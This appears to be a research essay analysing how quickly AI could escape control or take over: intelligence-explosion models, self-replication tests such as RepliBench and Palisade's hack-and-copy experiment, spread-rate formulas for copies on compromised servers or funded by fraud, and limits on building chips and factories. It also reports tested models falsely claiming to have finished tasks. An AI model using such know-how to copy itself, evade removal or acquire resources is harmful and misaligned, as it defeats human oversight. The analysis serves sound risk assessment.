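
A thousandfold improvement takes from six months to half a century, depending on r. The first doubling takes 4.5 months whatever r is, so even at the highest r in the range, about five months pass before doublings take a week.

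Better data might narrow the range, but the existing data have flaws that are hard to fix. Counting papers on language models misses ideas from other fields, such as the residual connections in today's language models, which owe much to work on computer vision. Software also improved for years while computing power grew, so some of the gains credited to software may have come from larger computers, which would make the estimates of r too high. Ho and Whitfill tried a second method, based on the growth of OpenAI's staff and computing budget since late 2022. Their figures work out to an r of about 0.96, just below the threshold.

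Even the growth of software efficiency, the better-studied half of the ratio, is uncertain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates from 2.5-fold a year for the largest training runs to tenfold a year for the whole process of building a model. If research input grew 2.5-fold a year, which is in the middle of the range for staff growth at leading companies, r would be 1 under the first estimate and about 2.5 under the second.

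The value λ = 1.40 is also odd. Jones meant λ to account for the effort duplicated when more researchers work at the same time, so it should be at most 1. Keeping r at 1.39 but lowering λ to 1 reduces β to 0.72 and delays the tenfold speed-up from 17 months to about 23, because λ − β determines how quickly progress speeds up, while r determines whether it does.

### Where the calculation starts

The 17-month figure cautiously assumes that progress on the first day of full automation is no faster than it is today. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens (word fragments) a day, while an AI agent uses around half a million on a research task of up to eight hours. If an agent could match a top researcher using the same number of tokens, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million top researchers. Even the low end of their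 range is two million, while leading companies now employ thousands of researchers.

Going from two thousand researchers to two million multiplies E by a thousand. With λ = 1.40, the equation then gives a speed-up of about 16,000 times, and the first doubling takes 12 minutes. Nobody who works on the model believes this result. The model was built from data in which research labour grew by a few per cent a year, and it has no limit on how much work people or machines can do at the same time.

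The true starting speed must lie between today's pace and that absurd result. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden modelled it as a separate quantity in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. They allowed for an initial speed-up of between 2 and 32 times, with a median of 8. Every time in the first table shrinks by the same factor. At 8 times, the first doubling takes 17 days, and doublings shrink to a week after about six weeks instead of 18 months. At 32 times, the first doubling takes a little over four days and the whole sequence finishes within 18 days.

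At the upper end of a published range of assumptions, a runaway happens within days or weeks. This requires full automation to arrive all at once, but companies are automating research piece by piece. In that case, much of the initial speed-up would happen while people are still doing part of the work and can see the pace rising. The fast case is more plausible if one obstacle holds back automation for a long time and is then overcome, so that millions of capable AI researchers start work at the same time.

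### Ord's theorem and the three-month training run

The standard model treats improvement as continuous. Each tiny gain in software immediately increases the workforce, which immediately finds the next gain. In reality, researchers have to finish an improvement before it can help them make another. Ord's paper, from August 2026, replaces the continuous equation with a sequence of loops. Let T_n be the length of the nth loop, its generation time, and ΔA_n the improvement it brings. He proves that A rises towards infinity at a finite date, which mathematicians call a vertical asymptote, exactly when

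$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} T_n < \infty \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \Delta A_n = \infty$$

The first condition means that infinitely many loops fit into a finite time, and the second means that their improvements add up to infinity. Both are necessary because finitely many finite improvements cannot add up to infinity.

The condition on time is harder to meet. If the first loop takes 90 days and the nth takes 90/n days, a hundred loops take 467 days, a thousand take 674 days, and the total keeps growing without limit. There would be no asymptote even if each loop multiplied A by a larger number than the last. If the loops shrink only slightly faster, as 90/n^1.01, the total time is finite, and even tiny, diminishing improvements can be enough. The total is also finite if each loop takes half as long as the one before. Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of AI theory, used this pattern in a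 1985 toy model in which AI doubled the speed of computers in two years, then in one year, then in six months, and reached infinite speed after four years.

Ord doubts that real loops can get that short. He therefore finds it plausible that the growth rate would rise for a while as machines take over from people, that growth would then be a fast exponential, with every loop taking the shortest time possible, and that it would finally level off. The standard model's hyperbolic curve would fit only the first stage.

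This rules out the last rows of the first table, but not dangerous speed. A loop that takes at least an hour has no asymptote but could still transform the world in a week. For judging claims about days, it is more useful to ask how long the loops are now and how quickly they could get shorter. The largest training runs take about three months. If each run took 10% less time than the last, getting from 90 days to one day would take 43 runs and nearly two and a half years. If each took half as long as the last, it would take seven runs and six months.

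Suppose instead that the runs stay at three months and the research workforce improves only when a new model is ready. Rounding β to 1 and keeping the starting pace of the first table, software quality then follows the rule

$$A_{n+1} = A_n + 0.404\,A_n^{1.4}$$

After 18 months, or six loops, the software is about 18 times as good as it was at the start, compared with roughly 2,000 times in the continuous model. It passes 2,000 times after 30 months. The training run has delayed the explosion by a year, which is useful, but the next model is ten times better than the one before it, and the one after that is 24 times better again. A slow loop therefore doesn't make progress gradual, because the gains all arrive on the day a model finishes training. Someone who saw only the released models might well describe that as a jump within days.

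A company need not wait for a full training run, however. It can improve a finished model with further training, known as post-training, or give it better tools and instructions. Some of these loops take days or hours. How much they can add before they run out is less clear. Cunningham and colleagues call the likely result a growth spurt. If a system has two necessary parts whose computing costs add up, its overall efficiency is given by

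$$\frac{1}{A} = \frac{1}{A_1} + \frac{1}{A_2}$$

Suppose both parts use the same amount of resources today and AI can improve only the second. Even if the second part came to need no resources, A would only double. If that part instead used 90% of the resources, improving it could raise A at most tenfold, which is a little over three doublings. Some parts also have known limits. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed. A thousandfold improvement within days would need about ten doublings from the fast loops alone, before the next full training run. Nobody has shown whether the fast loops can provide that many.

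### Experiments need computers

AI researchers test their ideas on computers, so a company with a million automated researchers but no more chips than before might have far more ideas than it could test. Whether this would stop an explosion depends on how well thinking can replace experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, more research effort can make up for a shortage of computing power, but if it is below 1, the shortage limits progress however many researchers the company adds.

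Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period. If companies responded by shifting their spending strongly towards computing, then computing and researchers must be good substitutes. On this reading σ is 2.58, and a software explosion is possible whenever r is above 1.

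The second estimate counts experiments instead of computing. As the newest models grew, experiments of comparable size needed more computing, so their price rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, which suggests that they could not substitute researchers for experiments. The resulting estimate of σ is −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as research advances, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

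The same 27 data points support opposite conclusions, and Whitfill and Wu do not claim to know which is right. The data are also rough, because Whitfill and Wu relied on a single report about OpenAI in 2024 to assume that every company always used one-third as much computing for research as for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for the same company and year that puts 90% of research and development computing into experiments and only 10% into final training runs. A constant error in the ratio would not affect the result, but when estimates for a single year differ this much, it is hard to trust that the ratio stayed constant for ten years.

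Ho and Whitfill also consider the intermediate case, where σ equals 1. If computing accounts for two-thirds of research spending, r falls to a third of its standard value, which puts all their central estimates below 1. The explosion then dies out, although progress is still faster for a time than without automation.

Even when σ is below 1, the limit may be higher than the word "bottleneck" suggests. If computing and labour count equally today and computing stays fixed, unlimited labour can speed up research by at most

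$$2^{\,\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

The limit is 2 when σ is 0.5, 4 when it is 0.67, and 32 when it is 0.83. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, a rough research note from 2025, reaches a limit of about 30 for a σ of 0.83. At 30 times today's pace, software quality doubles every four or five days. So anyone who argues that this bottleneck rules out very fast progress has to show that computing and labour are strong complements, as in Whitfill and Wu's second estimate, and not just that they are complements.

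Researchers might also be able to learn more from small experiments. AI companies already use small models to predict how much larger ones will behave, and better predictions would let them learn more with the same chips. But some methods give large gains only at large scale, and small experiments would miss those. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing what they discover, which would be better evidence than companies' own reports.

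### Too many researchers, and tasks only people can do

A factory that doubles its workers, machines and materials can make at least twice as much, but two research teams that do the same work make only one discovery. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that the standard model overlooks this at the scale that matters. The model's parameter λ allows for some duplication, but the model still allows progress to become arbitrarily fast with enough researchers. He gives the example of a robot factory whose productivity no number of engineers could double in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test each improvement before starting on the next.

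AI research also includes steps that must happen in order. In every training run, some calculations need the results of earlier ones. Extra chips let a company run more experiments at the same time but do not shorten any single experiment. A million AI researchers also need to divide up the work, avoid repeating each other and combine what they find. Trammell calls whatever helps with this "parallelization technology", and in his model the outcome depends on how fast it improves. If it keeps up with the number of researchers, the standard prediction holds. If it falls somewhat behind, the explosion still happens but takes longer. If it falls far behind, automation raises the growth rate once, and the rate then stays constant.

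Trammell expects AI researchers to be much easier to coordinate than human ones, since new copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and results immediately. Automation might therefore bring a large one-time gain. But copies also share the same blind spots, so a million of them may explore fewer ideas than their number suggests. Nobody has measured how quickly the limit rises. As one test, he proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem and a fixed time, to see when extra agents stop helping. His argument matters for claims about days because fewer sequential steps fit into a shorter period, however many researchers there are.

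Tasks that AI can't yet do also limit the speedup. If people still have to do a share h of today's work at their own pace, research as a whole can speed up by at most a factor of 1/h, even if AI does everything else instantly. For software to double every week, research has to run about 20 times as fast as today, so people could do no more than 5% of today's work. For it to double every day, their share would have to be under 1%. A few approvals, judgements or repairs that need a person could keep the process from reaching that speed, unless the company decides to do without them.

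Davidson and three economists examined this limit in a July 2026 paper. They modelled AI research as part of a network in which software, hardware and the wider economy speed each other up, and worked out when these feedback loops together are strong enough to make progress accelerate. According to Chan and colleagues, Davidson's team found that sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research could in principle cause an explosion even if some tasks stay hard to automate, because the share of tasks left to people shrinks too quickly to prevent it. This makes an eventual explosion more likely, but it is weaker support for one within days, since part of the effect depends on hardware. There is no evidence yet about which tasks will stay hard to automate, or for how long.

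### What the companies' own figures show

Companies say they have already automated a good deal of AI research. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic says that AI wrote over 80% of the code the company approved in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. It also says that in August 2026 AI did 26% of the company's research and development work by itself, with people supervising only in broad terms, up from 1% in March. OpenAI and Google report that their staff use AI in almost all technical work.

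These shares are different from speed-ups, which depend on how much work is left to people. If writing code takes 40% of a researcher's time and AI does four-fifths of it instantly, the researcher works about 1.5 times as fast. If AI handles 26% of all research and people do the remaining 74% at their old pace, the total is only 1.35 times what people would have done alone. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work AI had led, so the 26% figure depends on how accurate those ratings are. The increase over six months is more striking than the level. If it continued for another year or two, the share left to people could become so small that the 1/h limit would no longer matter much.

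Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company has not reached the point where AI designs and develops its own successor. It adds that this "is not inevitable" but could come sooner than most institutions are ready for. GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. Chan and colleagues nevertheless report extrapolations in which AI completes months-long research projects by mid-2028.

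Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the loop as a whole by estimating how much more productive AI research becomes when the best AI gains one point on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. They calculate that each point must raise research productivity by at least 15% for progress to keep speeding up without more staff or computers. They estimate the actual gain at about 9%, based on the productivity gains that AI engineers have reported since coding agents appeared. The loop is therefore too weak to sustain an acceleration by itself, but it has been getting stronger.

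In the model, even a loop at 60% of the threshold makes steady growth in staff and computing produce 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 times as much long-run progress as it would without the loop. At 12% per point the multiplier would be 5, and at 14% it would be 15. Progress could therefore become several times faster before the loop reaches the threshold, and anyone with the right data would be able to see it getting closer. The broad index has risen at a fairly steady rate since 2024, which fits a loop still well short of the threshold.

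The 9% and 15% are rough estimates. In a 2026 note for METR, which measures what AI systems can do, Cunningham and co-author Parker Whitfill called the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They wrote that none of the possible bottlenecks has overwhelming evidence behind it, so they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. No company has published how much of its research budget it spends on running AI researchers, so nobody can calculate how fast research input is growing.

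Crossing the threshold would not prove that an explosion had begun either. Ord shows that measurements over a limited period cannot establish whether growth will run away, because that depends on how the loop behaves at levels nobody has reached. Monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% is faster than exponential, but if the pattern continued, it would never become infinite in a finite time. He recommends that companies report how long their loops take, especially for the main training run and for post-training.

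The loop could also accelerate only some abilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow skills that improve AI software from the broad ones that the rest of the economy needs. AI learns fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and much of mathematics, so a company's models could improve rapidly there while remaining mediocre at running a business or planning a long project. For most purposes, that unevenness would make an acceleration less dangerous. But success at breaking into a computer is also easy to check, and that is one of the skills an AI would need to get away from the people running it.

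## What an AI system needs to copy itself and obtain money and computers

Software can multiply much faster than it improves. An AI system that copied itself onto other computers could do more work at once, though it would be no cleverer, and switching off one copy would no longer stop it. But copying an AI model is harder than copying a computer worm, because the model's files are millions or billions of times larger and few computers can run them.

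### The four requirements

In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organisation that tests advanced AI, introduced tests of whether a system can spread by itself. Its post *RepliBench* lists four abilities the system would need. It has to obtain its own weights, get copies running on new machines, acquire the money or computing power to run them, and keep its hold on those machines while people try to regain control.

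AISI wrote 20 evaluations of these abilities. In one, a model has to sign up for a cloud computing account. In another, it has to set up a copy of itself that can set up another copy. AISI ran the evaluations in sealed-off environments and, where it could, simulated outside services such as payment companies.

The best of the seven models AISI tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 evaluations. On the hardest versions, it reached that level on nine. This scoring is generous, because a model that succeeds only 7% of the time has about an even chance of at least one success in ten attempts, if the attempts are independent. Such a low success rate may be enough for a task that a system can repeat unnoticed, but not for one where the first failure alerts somebody.

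The models AISI tested were good at renting computers through a website and handling cryptocurrency. They failed every bank-style identity check and struggled to set up copies that kept running. Some claimed to have finished tasks they had not started, or refused to continue when they noticed the environment was simulated, so the scores may understate what they could do. AISI concluded that a model that fails some of the component tasks probably can't replicate in the real world, but a model that passes all of them separately might still fail to put them together.

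AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) gives results for 11 of the evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They were still better at obtaining money and computers than at running copies and keeping them going. AISI thought they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where a system has to complete all the steps in order without anyone noticing. If four steps each work 60% of the time, independently, all four work only 13% of the time, even without the risk of detection. AISI had seen no model try to replicate spontaneously.

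Those models are now more than a year old. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) instead measured models by the length of task they can complete half the time, where length is how long a person would need. It put GPT-5 at about 2 hours 17 minutes and estimated that autonomous replication would require several weeks. By May 2026 METR had measured at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which is about as much as its tasks can measure. If the length keeps doubling every four months, as it recently has, going from 16 hours to two working weeks would take another nine months. But the threshold of several weeks is an estimate, and weaker models have already managed large parts of autonomous replication under easy conditions.

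### How large a model is, and where it fits

Take a model with a trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights), stored at one byte each. It fills about a terabyte. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, sending it takes

$$\frac{8\times10^{12}\ \text{bits}}{10^{9}\ \text{bits per second}} = 8{,}000\ \text{seconds} \approx 2.2\ \text{hours}$$

A terabyte is more than two billion times the size of the Slammer worm. Slammer could run on an ordinary office server, but a large AI model needs specialised chips with enough fast memory to hold all of its weights. A common type of server has eight chips with 80 gigabytes each, or 640 gigabytes in total, which is too little to hold a terabyte of weights.

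The table extends the calculation to other sizes. The number of chips covers only the weights, and a working system needs some additional memory.

| Parameters | Size at one byte each | Time to send at one gigabit per second | 80-gigabyte chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion | 27 gigabytes | 4 minutes | 1 |
| 122 billion | 122 gigabytes | 16 minutes | 2 |
| 1 trillion | 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 13 |
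| 10 trillion | 10 terabytes | 22 hours | 125 |

Suitable hardware is a much tighter limit on copying than the network. If transfer time were the only limit and every copy of the trillion-parameter model sent itself to one new machine at a time, the number of copies could double every 2.2 hours and grow a millionfold in under two days. But a million copies would need 13 million chips, and the system would have to rent, buy or break into every machine that held them.

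Storing each parameter in half a byte usually reduces quality somewhat, but it shrinks the trillion-parameter model to 500 gigabytes, which fits into one server. Eight newer chips with 141 gigabytes of memory each can just hold the full terabyte. A system can also split a model across several servers, which is workable if nobody needs quick answers. For a very large model, each server passes on an intermediate result of only about 32 kilobytes per token, so a connection of one gigabyte per second could carry roughly 30,000 tokens a second.

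The simplest way to reduce the hardware an AI system needs to copy itself is to use a smaller model. A 27-billion-parameter model runs on a single chip, and many more people own one suitable chip than own a server full of them. Small models are usually less capable than large ones of the same generation, but they often match large models from a year or so earlier.

A system could also leave its weights where they are and copy only the program that runs the agent. That program is small and can send its requests to a model on an AI company's computers. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* that METR's original 2023 framework for testing replication did not require a system to copy its weights. An agent of this kind could spread to ordinary machines about as fast as ordinary software. But it would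 depend on an account that the AI company could close, and if all the copies used the same company, that company could stop them all.

### Palisade's experiment

Pan and colleagues also tested whether an AI system could copy itself to a second machine. They gave it direct access, so it did not have to break in, and a model with 32 billion parameters set up a working copy in 70% of trials. In May 2026 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI abilities, reported a test of the whole sequence in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). The researchers instructed agents to break into a second machine, copy a model and its supporting software onto it, and get the copy running. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests.

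Four of the models were versions of Qwen, whose weights anyone can download, and these copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models cannot access their own weights, so they copied the largest of the Qwen models instead.

| Model | What it copied | Success when it did not refuse | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 19% (9 of 47) | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Itself | 0% (0 of 25) | 0% |
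| Qwen3.6-35B | Itself | 13% (4 of 31) | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 33% (16 of 48) | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6% (2 of 36) | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 16% (6 of 37) | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 81% (29 of 36) | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0% (0 of 47) | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0% (0 of 85) | 0% |
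| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 33% (12 of 36) | 15% |

The numbers of runs are small, so a measured rate of 33% could mean a true rate anywhere from about 20% to 50%. But the rise from 6% to 81% in nine months is much too large to be chance. The earlier Claude models had trouble getting a copy working after they broke in. Opus 4.5 gained full control of the target in all 37 runs but got a copy working in only six. Opus 4.6 had largely solved this problem, which was also the weakest area in AISI's tests a few months before.

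Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes. The largest Qwen model has about 119 gigabytes of weights, which would take 16 minutes to send at one gigabit per second, so much of the time probably went into installing and starting the software. In some runs the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from its own machine, without anyone suggesting it. Obtaining the weights is hardly an obstacle when a model's makers have published them.

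Air and colleagues also tested whether copies could make further copies. In one setup, each new round started from a successful copy, and Qwen3.5-122B's success rate fell from 19% in the first round to 9% in the second and 6% in the third, where the targets were different. If those rates are independent, three successes in a row would happen about once in a thousand tries. In another setup, Qwen3.6-27B started on a machine in Canada and spread through the United States and Finland to India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, without human help after the first instruction. This demonstrated that such a spread is possible but didn't measure how often it would happen.

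The conditions made replication easier. The researchers told the agents to replicate and gave them the target's address. Each target had one simple weakness, nobody defending it, and none of the monitoring or protective software that a company would normally use. It also stored login details where real websites seldom keep them, and it already had the right chips and enough disk space. A security expert quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* said that malicious software has copied itself between machines for decades, but that as far as he knew nobody had done this with a locally run language model outside a laboratory. The experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worried more about criminals using AI agents than about AI getting out of control on its own.

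The easy conditions matter more for the break-in than for the copying. Once an agent controls a machine, installing a model on it works in much the same way whether the machine was well or badly defended. It is less certain how often current agents could gain control of real machines, though the hacking of Hugging Face in July 2026 shows that they sometimes can. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding machines that have suitable chips, are reachable over the internet and have a weakness the agent can exploit, but they did not test this.

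### How fast stolen machines could multiply the copies

The time an agent needs to find and take over its next machine matters more than the half-hour or hour it needs to copy itself. Let F be the average number of days a copy needs to take over one more suitable machine, and L the average number of days before somebody removes the copy. While there are still plenty of targets, the number of copies doubles every

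$$\frac{\ln 2}{1/F - 1/L}\ \text{days}$$

If F is larger than L, people remove copies faster than new ones appear, and the population dies out. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. The next table uses that figure for L, which probably favors the AI, because owners of expensive chips should notice sooner if the chips are suddenly busy with other work.

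| Time to take over one more machine | Doubling time | Time to grow a millionfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 42 minutes | 14 hours |
| 1 day | 18 hours | 15 days |
| 5 days | 1 week | 5 months |
| 9 days | 2 months | 3.4 years |
| More than 10 days | Shrinks | Never |

Palisade measured up to an hour per copy in an experiment where the next target was already known. Under those conditions, only the first row is achievable. Nobody has published a measurement of F for real targets. F would also rise as the easiest machines ran out, just as the growth of worms slowed when they ran out of vulnerable computers. Air and colleagues say that only a small fraction of internet-connected servers have suitable chips, but they expect that fraction to grow and capable models to get smaller.

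The worst case would be a single weakness shared by thousands of servers with AI chips. An agent that found it would not have to search for a new way into each server, so F could fall to an hour or less. Data centres, like the networks the worms infected, contain many nearly identical machines.

### Earning the money instead

An agent could also pay for its computers. Segerie (2024), in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, uses the example of a chip that rents for a dollar an hour. An agent that can earn more than that can pay for itself and save up for a second agent, which can do the same. Segerie expects the number of agents to grow exponentially at first and then level off.

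The speed depends on how much money a new copy needs before it can start. If that sum is K, and an agent earns m dollars an hour and spends c, the number of agents doubles every

$$\frac{K}{m-c}\ \text{hours}$$

Suppose an agent earns two dollars an hour and pays one to rent its computer. If it needs a week's rent in advance for each new copy, the population doubles every week. If it has to buy a $2,000 graphics card for each copy instead, each doubling takes 12 weeks. To double every day, even with rented computers, it would have to earn eight dollars an hour, and every new copy would have to find equally profitable work. Theft could be much faster, since one large theft could pay for thousands of copies at once.

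AISI found in 2025 that models could sometimes persuade simulated people to give them money but could not pass the checks needed for an ordinary bank account. Cryptocurrency avoids some of those checks. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) argues that an agent able to acquire cryptocurrency can in practice acquire resources in general, because cryptocurrency is so easy to exchange for goods and services. Tests of self-replication have therefore included setting up a Bitcoin wallet, though this is much easier than earning money to put in it.

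METR made the most detailed estimate of how far self-copying AI agents could spread in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (November 2024). In one common kind of fraud, criminals pose as an executive or a supplier by email to get a company to send them money. METR estimated that AI agents would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year if they took over 5% of that market. Buying chips could be harder for them because they would not be legal entities, but METR doubted that basic identity checks would stop them. It also estimated that gaming cards sold in ordinary shops made up about a tenth of the computing power then available for running AI models. METR concluded that there was no decisive barrier to such agents becoming very numerous.

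Air and colleagues give a rental price of one to two dollars an hour for the type of chip that runs the smaller Qwen models. At two dollars, $100 million a year pays for about 5,700 chips running day and night. Those chips could run about 5,700 copies of the 27-billion-parameter model, but only about 440 copies of a trillion-parameter model. Each copy can work on many tasks at the same time, so the number of agents could be much higher. An operation of this size would be a large criminal organisation, and police would struggle to shut it all down. It would still have far fewer chips than the leading AI companies, which have hundreds of thousands each.

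METR's conclusion is about how large such a population could become, not how soon. Winning 5% of any market takes time, even for AI agents that commit crimes around the clock, and victims and banks would adapt as losses grew. METR lowered the threat's priority because it was unclear whether replicating agents would be an important danger even if they could survive.

### Whether the copies would fall behind

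The discussion below Segerie's post was mostly about this last point. Critics argued that escaped agents would have to hide from the authorities while improving themselves as fast as the leading AI companies improve their systems, with far less computing power. The more chips they used, the easier they would be to find. Even if the agents got money through crime, the critics thought governments could make it hard to spend on computers. They also expected people to deliberately give millions of other AI systems access to sensitive work, including AI research, and thought those systems could do more harm from inside than the escaped agents could.

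The growth model of AI research supports part of this. If a project has the same software as the leader but a thousandth of the research effort, its software improves at (1/1000)^λ times the leader's speed. That is a thousandth when λ is 1, and less when λ is larger. So a small network of escaped agents could hardly win a research race.

An escaped agent might not need to do its own research, though. AISI's report puts the gap between the best models that companies keep private and the best that anyone can download at four to eight months. Escaped agents could stay within a year of the leaders by switching to each new downloadable model, and they might also steal newer ones. But an agent that replaces its weights with another model's has not copied itself, and the new model may not continue the old one's plans.

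Those who took the threat more seriously made a narrower claim than Segerie, who thought the world was approaching a point of no return. They argued that agents of about human ability would be hard to eliminate, even with a determined effort. People around the world own many chips that no government tracks, and some countries might not cooperate. One participant had just rented 24 data-centre chips without showing identification. The agents could also split into many separate groups, so that finding one would not lead to the rest. The participant who made this case in most detail did not claim that such agents would get even 5% of the world's AI chips, or that they could cause a massive disaster at that level of ability.

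They also disagreed about what would happen if governments made AI companies slow down. One side argued that escaped agents would not obey and might then catch up. The critics replied that a world able to pause AI development could also cut off most of the agents' computing power. The first side accepted that this would reduce the danger, but thought it would be harder than inspecting companies with offices and employees.

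Both sides could be right, because the critics were mostly asking whether escaped agents would matter compared with everything else AI is doing, while the others were asking whether anybody could get rid of them. The critics' argument is more relevant to a runaway within days. A network that starts with a few stolen chips and falls behind over the following months would not take over the world. People could still permanently lose control of that one system, much as Australia lost control of its rabbits.

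### Which steps could take days

The next table compares a small model that anybody can download with a company's most advanced model. Only the time to start a small copy is based on direct measurement. The transfer times come from the arithmetic above, and the other entries are rough judgements.

| Step | Small public model | A company's most advanced model |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining the weights | Minutes | Unknown, since it needs a successful theft, then hours or days to send |
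| Starting a copy on a suitable machine | 30 to 60 minutes | Hours to days |
| Taking over further machines | From an hour to weeks for each | Probably longer, because each copy needs many chips |
| Renting machines with money in hand | Hours to days | Days for a few copies, weeks or more for thousands |
| Earning enough to multiply | Weeks to months | Months |
| Buying chips and setting them up | Weeks | Months |

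A small public model could spread to many machines within days if those machines were easy to find and shared a weakness. Showing that its copies can last would take longer, because a copy that has survived for two days has not shown that it can survive for a month. Based on what is publicly known, it is much harder to see how the most advanced models could spread as quickly starting from nothing, because they need the most hardware. For now, the models that spread most easily are also the least able to make use of the machines they reach.

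That could change if one break-in gave an agent control of a large data centre. It would have thousands of suitable machines with fast connections between them, and could multiply without first earning money or finding more targets. A system running inside the company that made it starts even closer to that position. The weights and running chips are already there, and the company pays for the electricity, so the system might need only a change in what it is allowed to run.

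## How fast new chips, energy and factories could be built

Better software and extra copies both run on existing chips, so an AI system that keeps growing will eventually need more chips and electricity. To act in the physical world without relying on people, it would also need robots and factories. Adding any of these now takes months or years. Anyone who claims that a very capable system could gain great physical power within days therefore has to name a much faster way of building, or explain how the system could gain that power without building anything.

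### What takes how long today

New chip plants built between 1990 and 2020 took an average of 682 days from the start of construction to first production, according to a 2021 count by John VerWey of Georgetown University. Advanced plants can take longer. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's AI chips, began building its first Arizona plant in 2021 and reached volume production in late 2024. Even in a finished plant, making an advanced chip takes about three months.

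AI chips also need a special kind of fast memory, which comes almost entirely from three companies. One of them, Micron, said in December 2025 that it had sold all it could make in 2026. A month later it broke ground on a plant in New York, where it expects production to start around 2030.

The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that a data centre takes two to three years to build and a new transmission line in a rich country takes four to eight. In the United States, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that a typical power plant completed in 2023 started operating nearly five years after its owners applied for a grid connection. A determined company can go much faster. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI set up 100,000 AI chips in Memphis in 122 days. But the chips already existed, and xAI used an empty factory and brought in gas turbines instead of waiting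 for the grid.

Ordinary factories are quicker to build than chip plants. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that, in the best case, a new robot factory takes six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an existing car plant takes six to ten months. The paper also looks at how fast production grew when demand suddenly jumped. American output of fighter planes grew 2.8-fold a year during the Second World War, doubling about every eight months. Synthetic rubber output grew fastest, doubling in a little over five months, but building that industry from almost nothing still took four years.

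The world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Their scarcest parts are precision gears, and the current supply would be enough for about 500,000 robots a year. If robots became very useful at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think production could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. They assume that people run the expansion, and they mostly leave out robots that help build robots. Their figures are therefore estimates of how fast today's industry could respond, and are a poor guide to what an AI-run industry could do.

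### Doubling times in nature and industry

A lead time is how long one cycle of a physical feedback loop takes, but the doubling time also depends on how much each cycle adds. If a group of factories took a year to build three more groups like itself, the number of factories would quadruple each year and so double every six months. But a six-month cycle, such as a long training run, is far too slow for daily doublings.

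Living things can double their numbers much faster. The bacterium *E. coli* can double every 20 minutes in warm, rich broth. At that rate, one cell's descendants would outweigh the Earth in less than two days, but the broth runs out first. Beth Gibson and colleagues estimated in 2018 that *E. coli* in the wild takes about 15 hours to double. The fastest-growing flowering plant known, a tiny duckweed, doubles in about 30 hours.

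| What doubles | Doubling time | Ten doublings take |
|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* in rich broth | 20 minutes | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| The fastest duckweed | 30 hours | 12.5 days |
| Rats in good conditions | 6 weeks | 14 months |
| An automated economy (estimated) | About a year | About 10 years |
| Industrial robots in use (latest doubling) | 6 years | 60 years |

Part of the difference is due to size, since small objects have more surface for their volume and can take in material faster. The bigger reason is that a bacterium carries all its own machinery and needs only simple food, whereas no factory can copy itself. Steelworks, mines, chip plants and power stations all have to increase together, and the slowest can hold back the rest.

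### How fast an automated economy could double

Suppose that AI could do all the thinking in an economy and robots all the physical work. The number of human workers would then no longer limit growth, because factories could build more robots. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), a rough research note from Forethought, estimates that the number of robots and factories could then double in about a year with today's physical technology.

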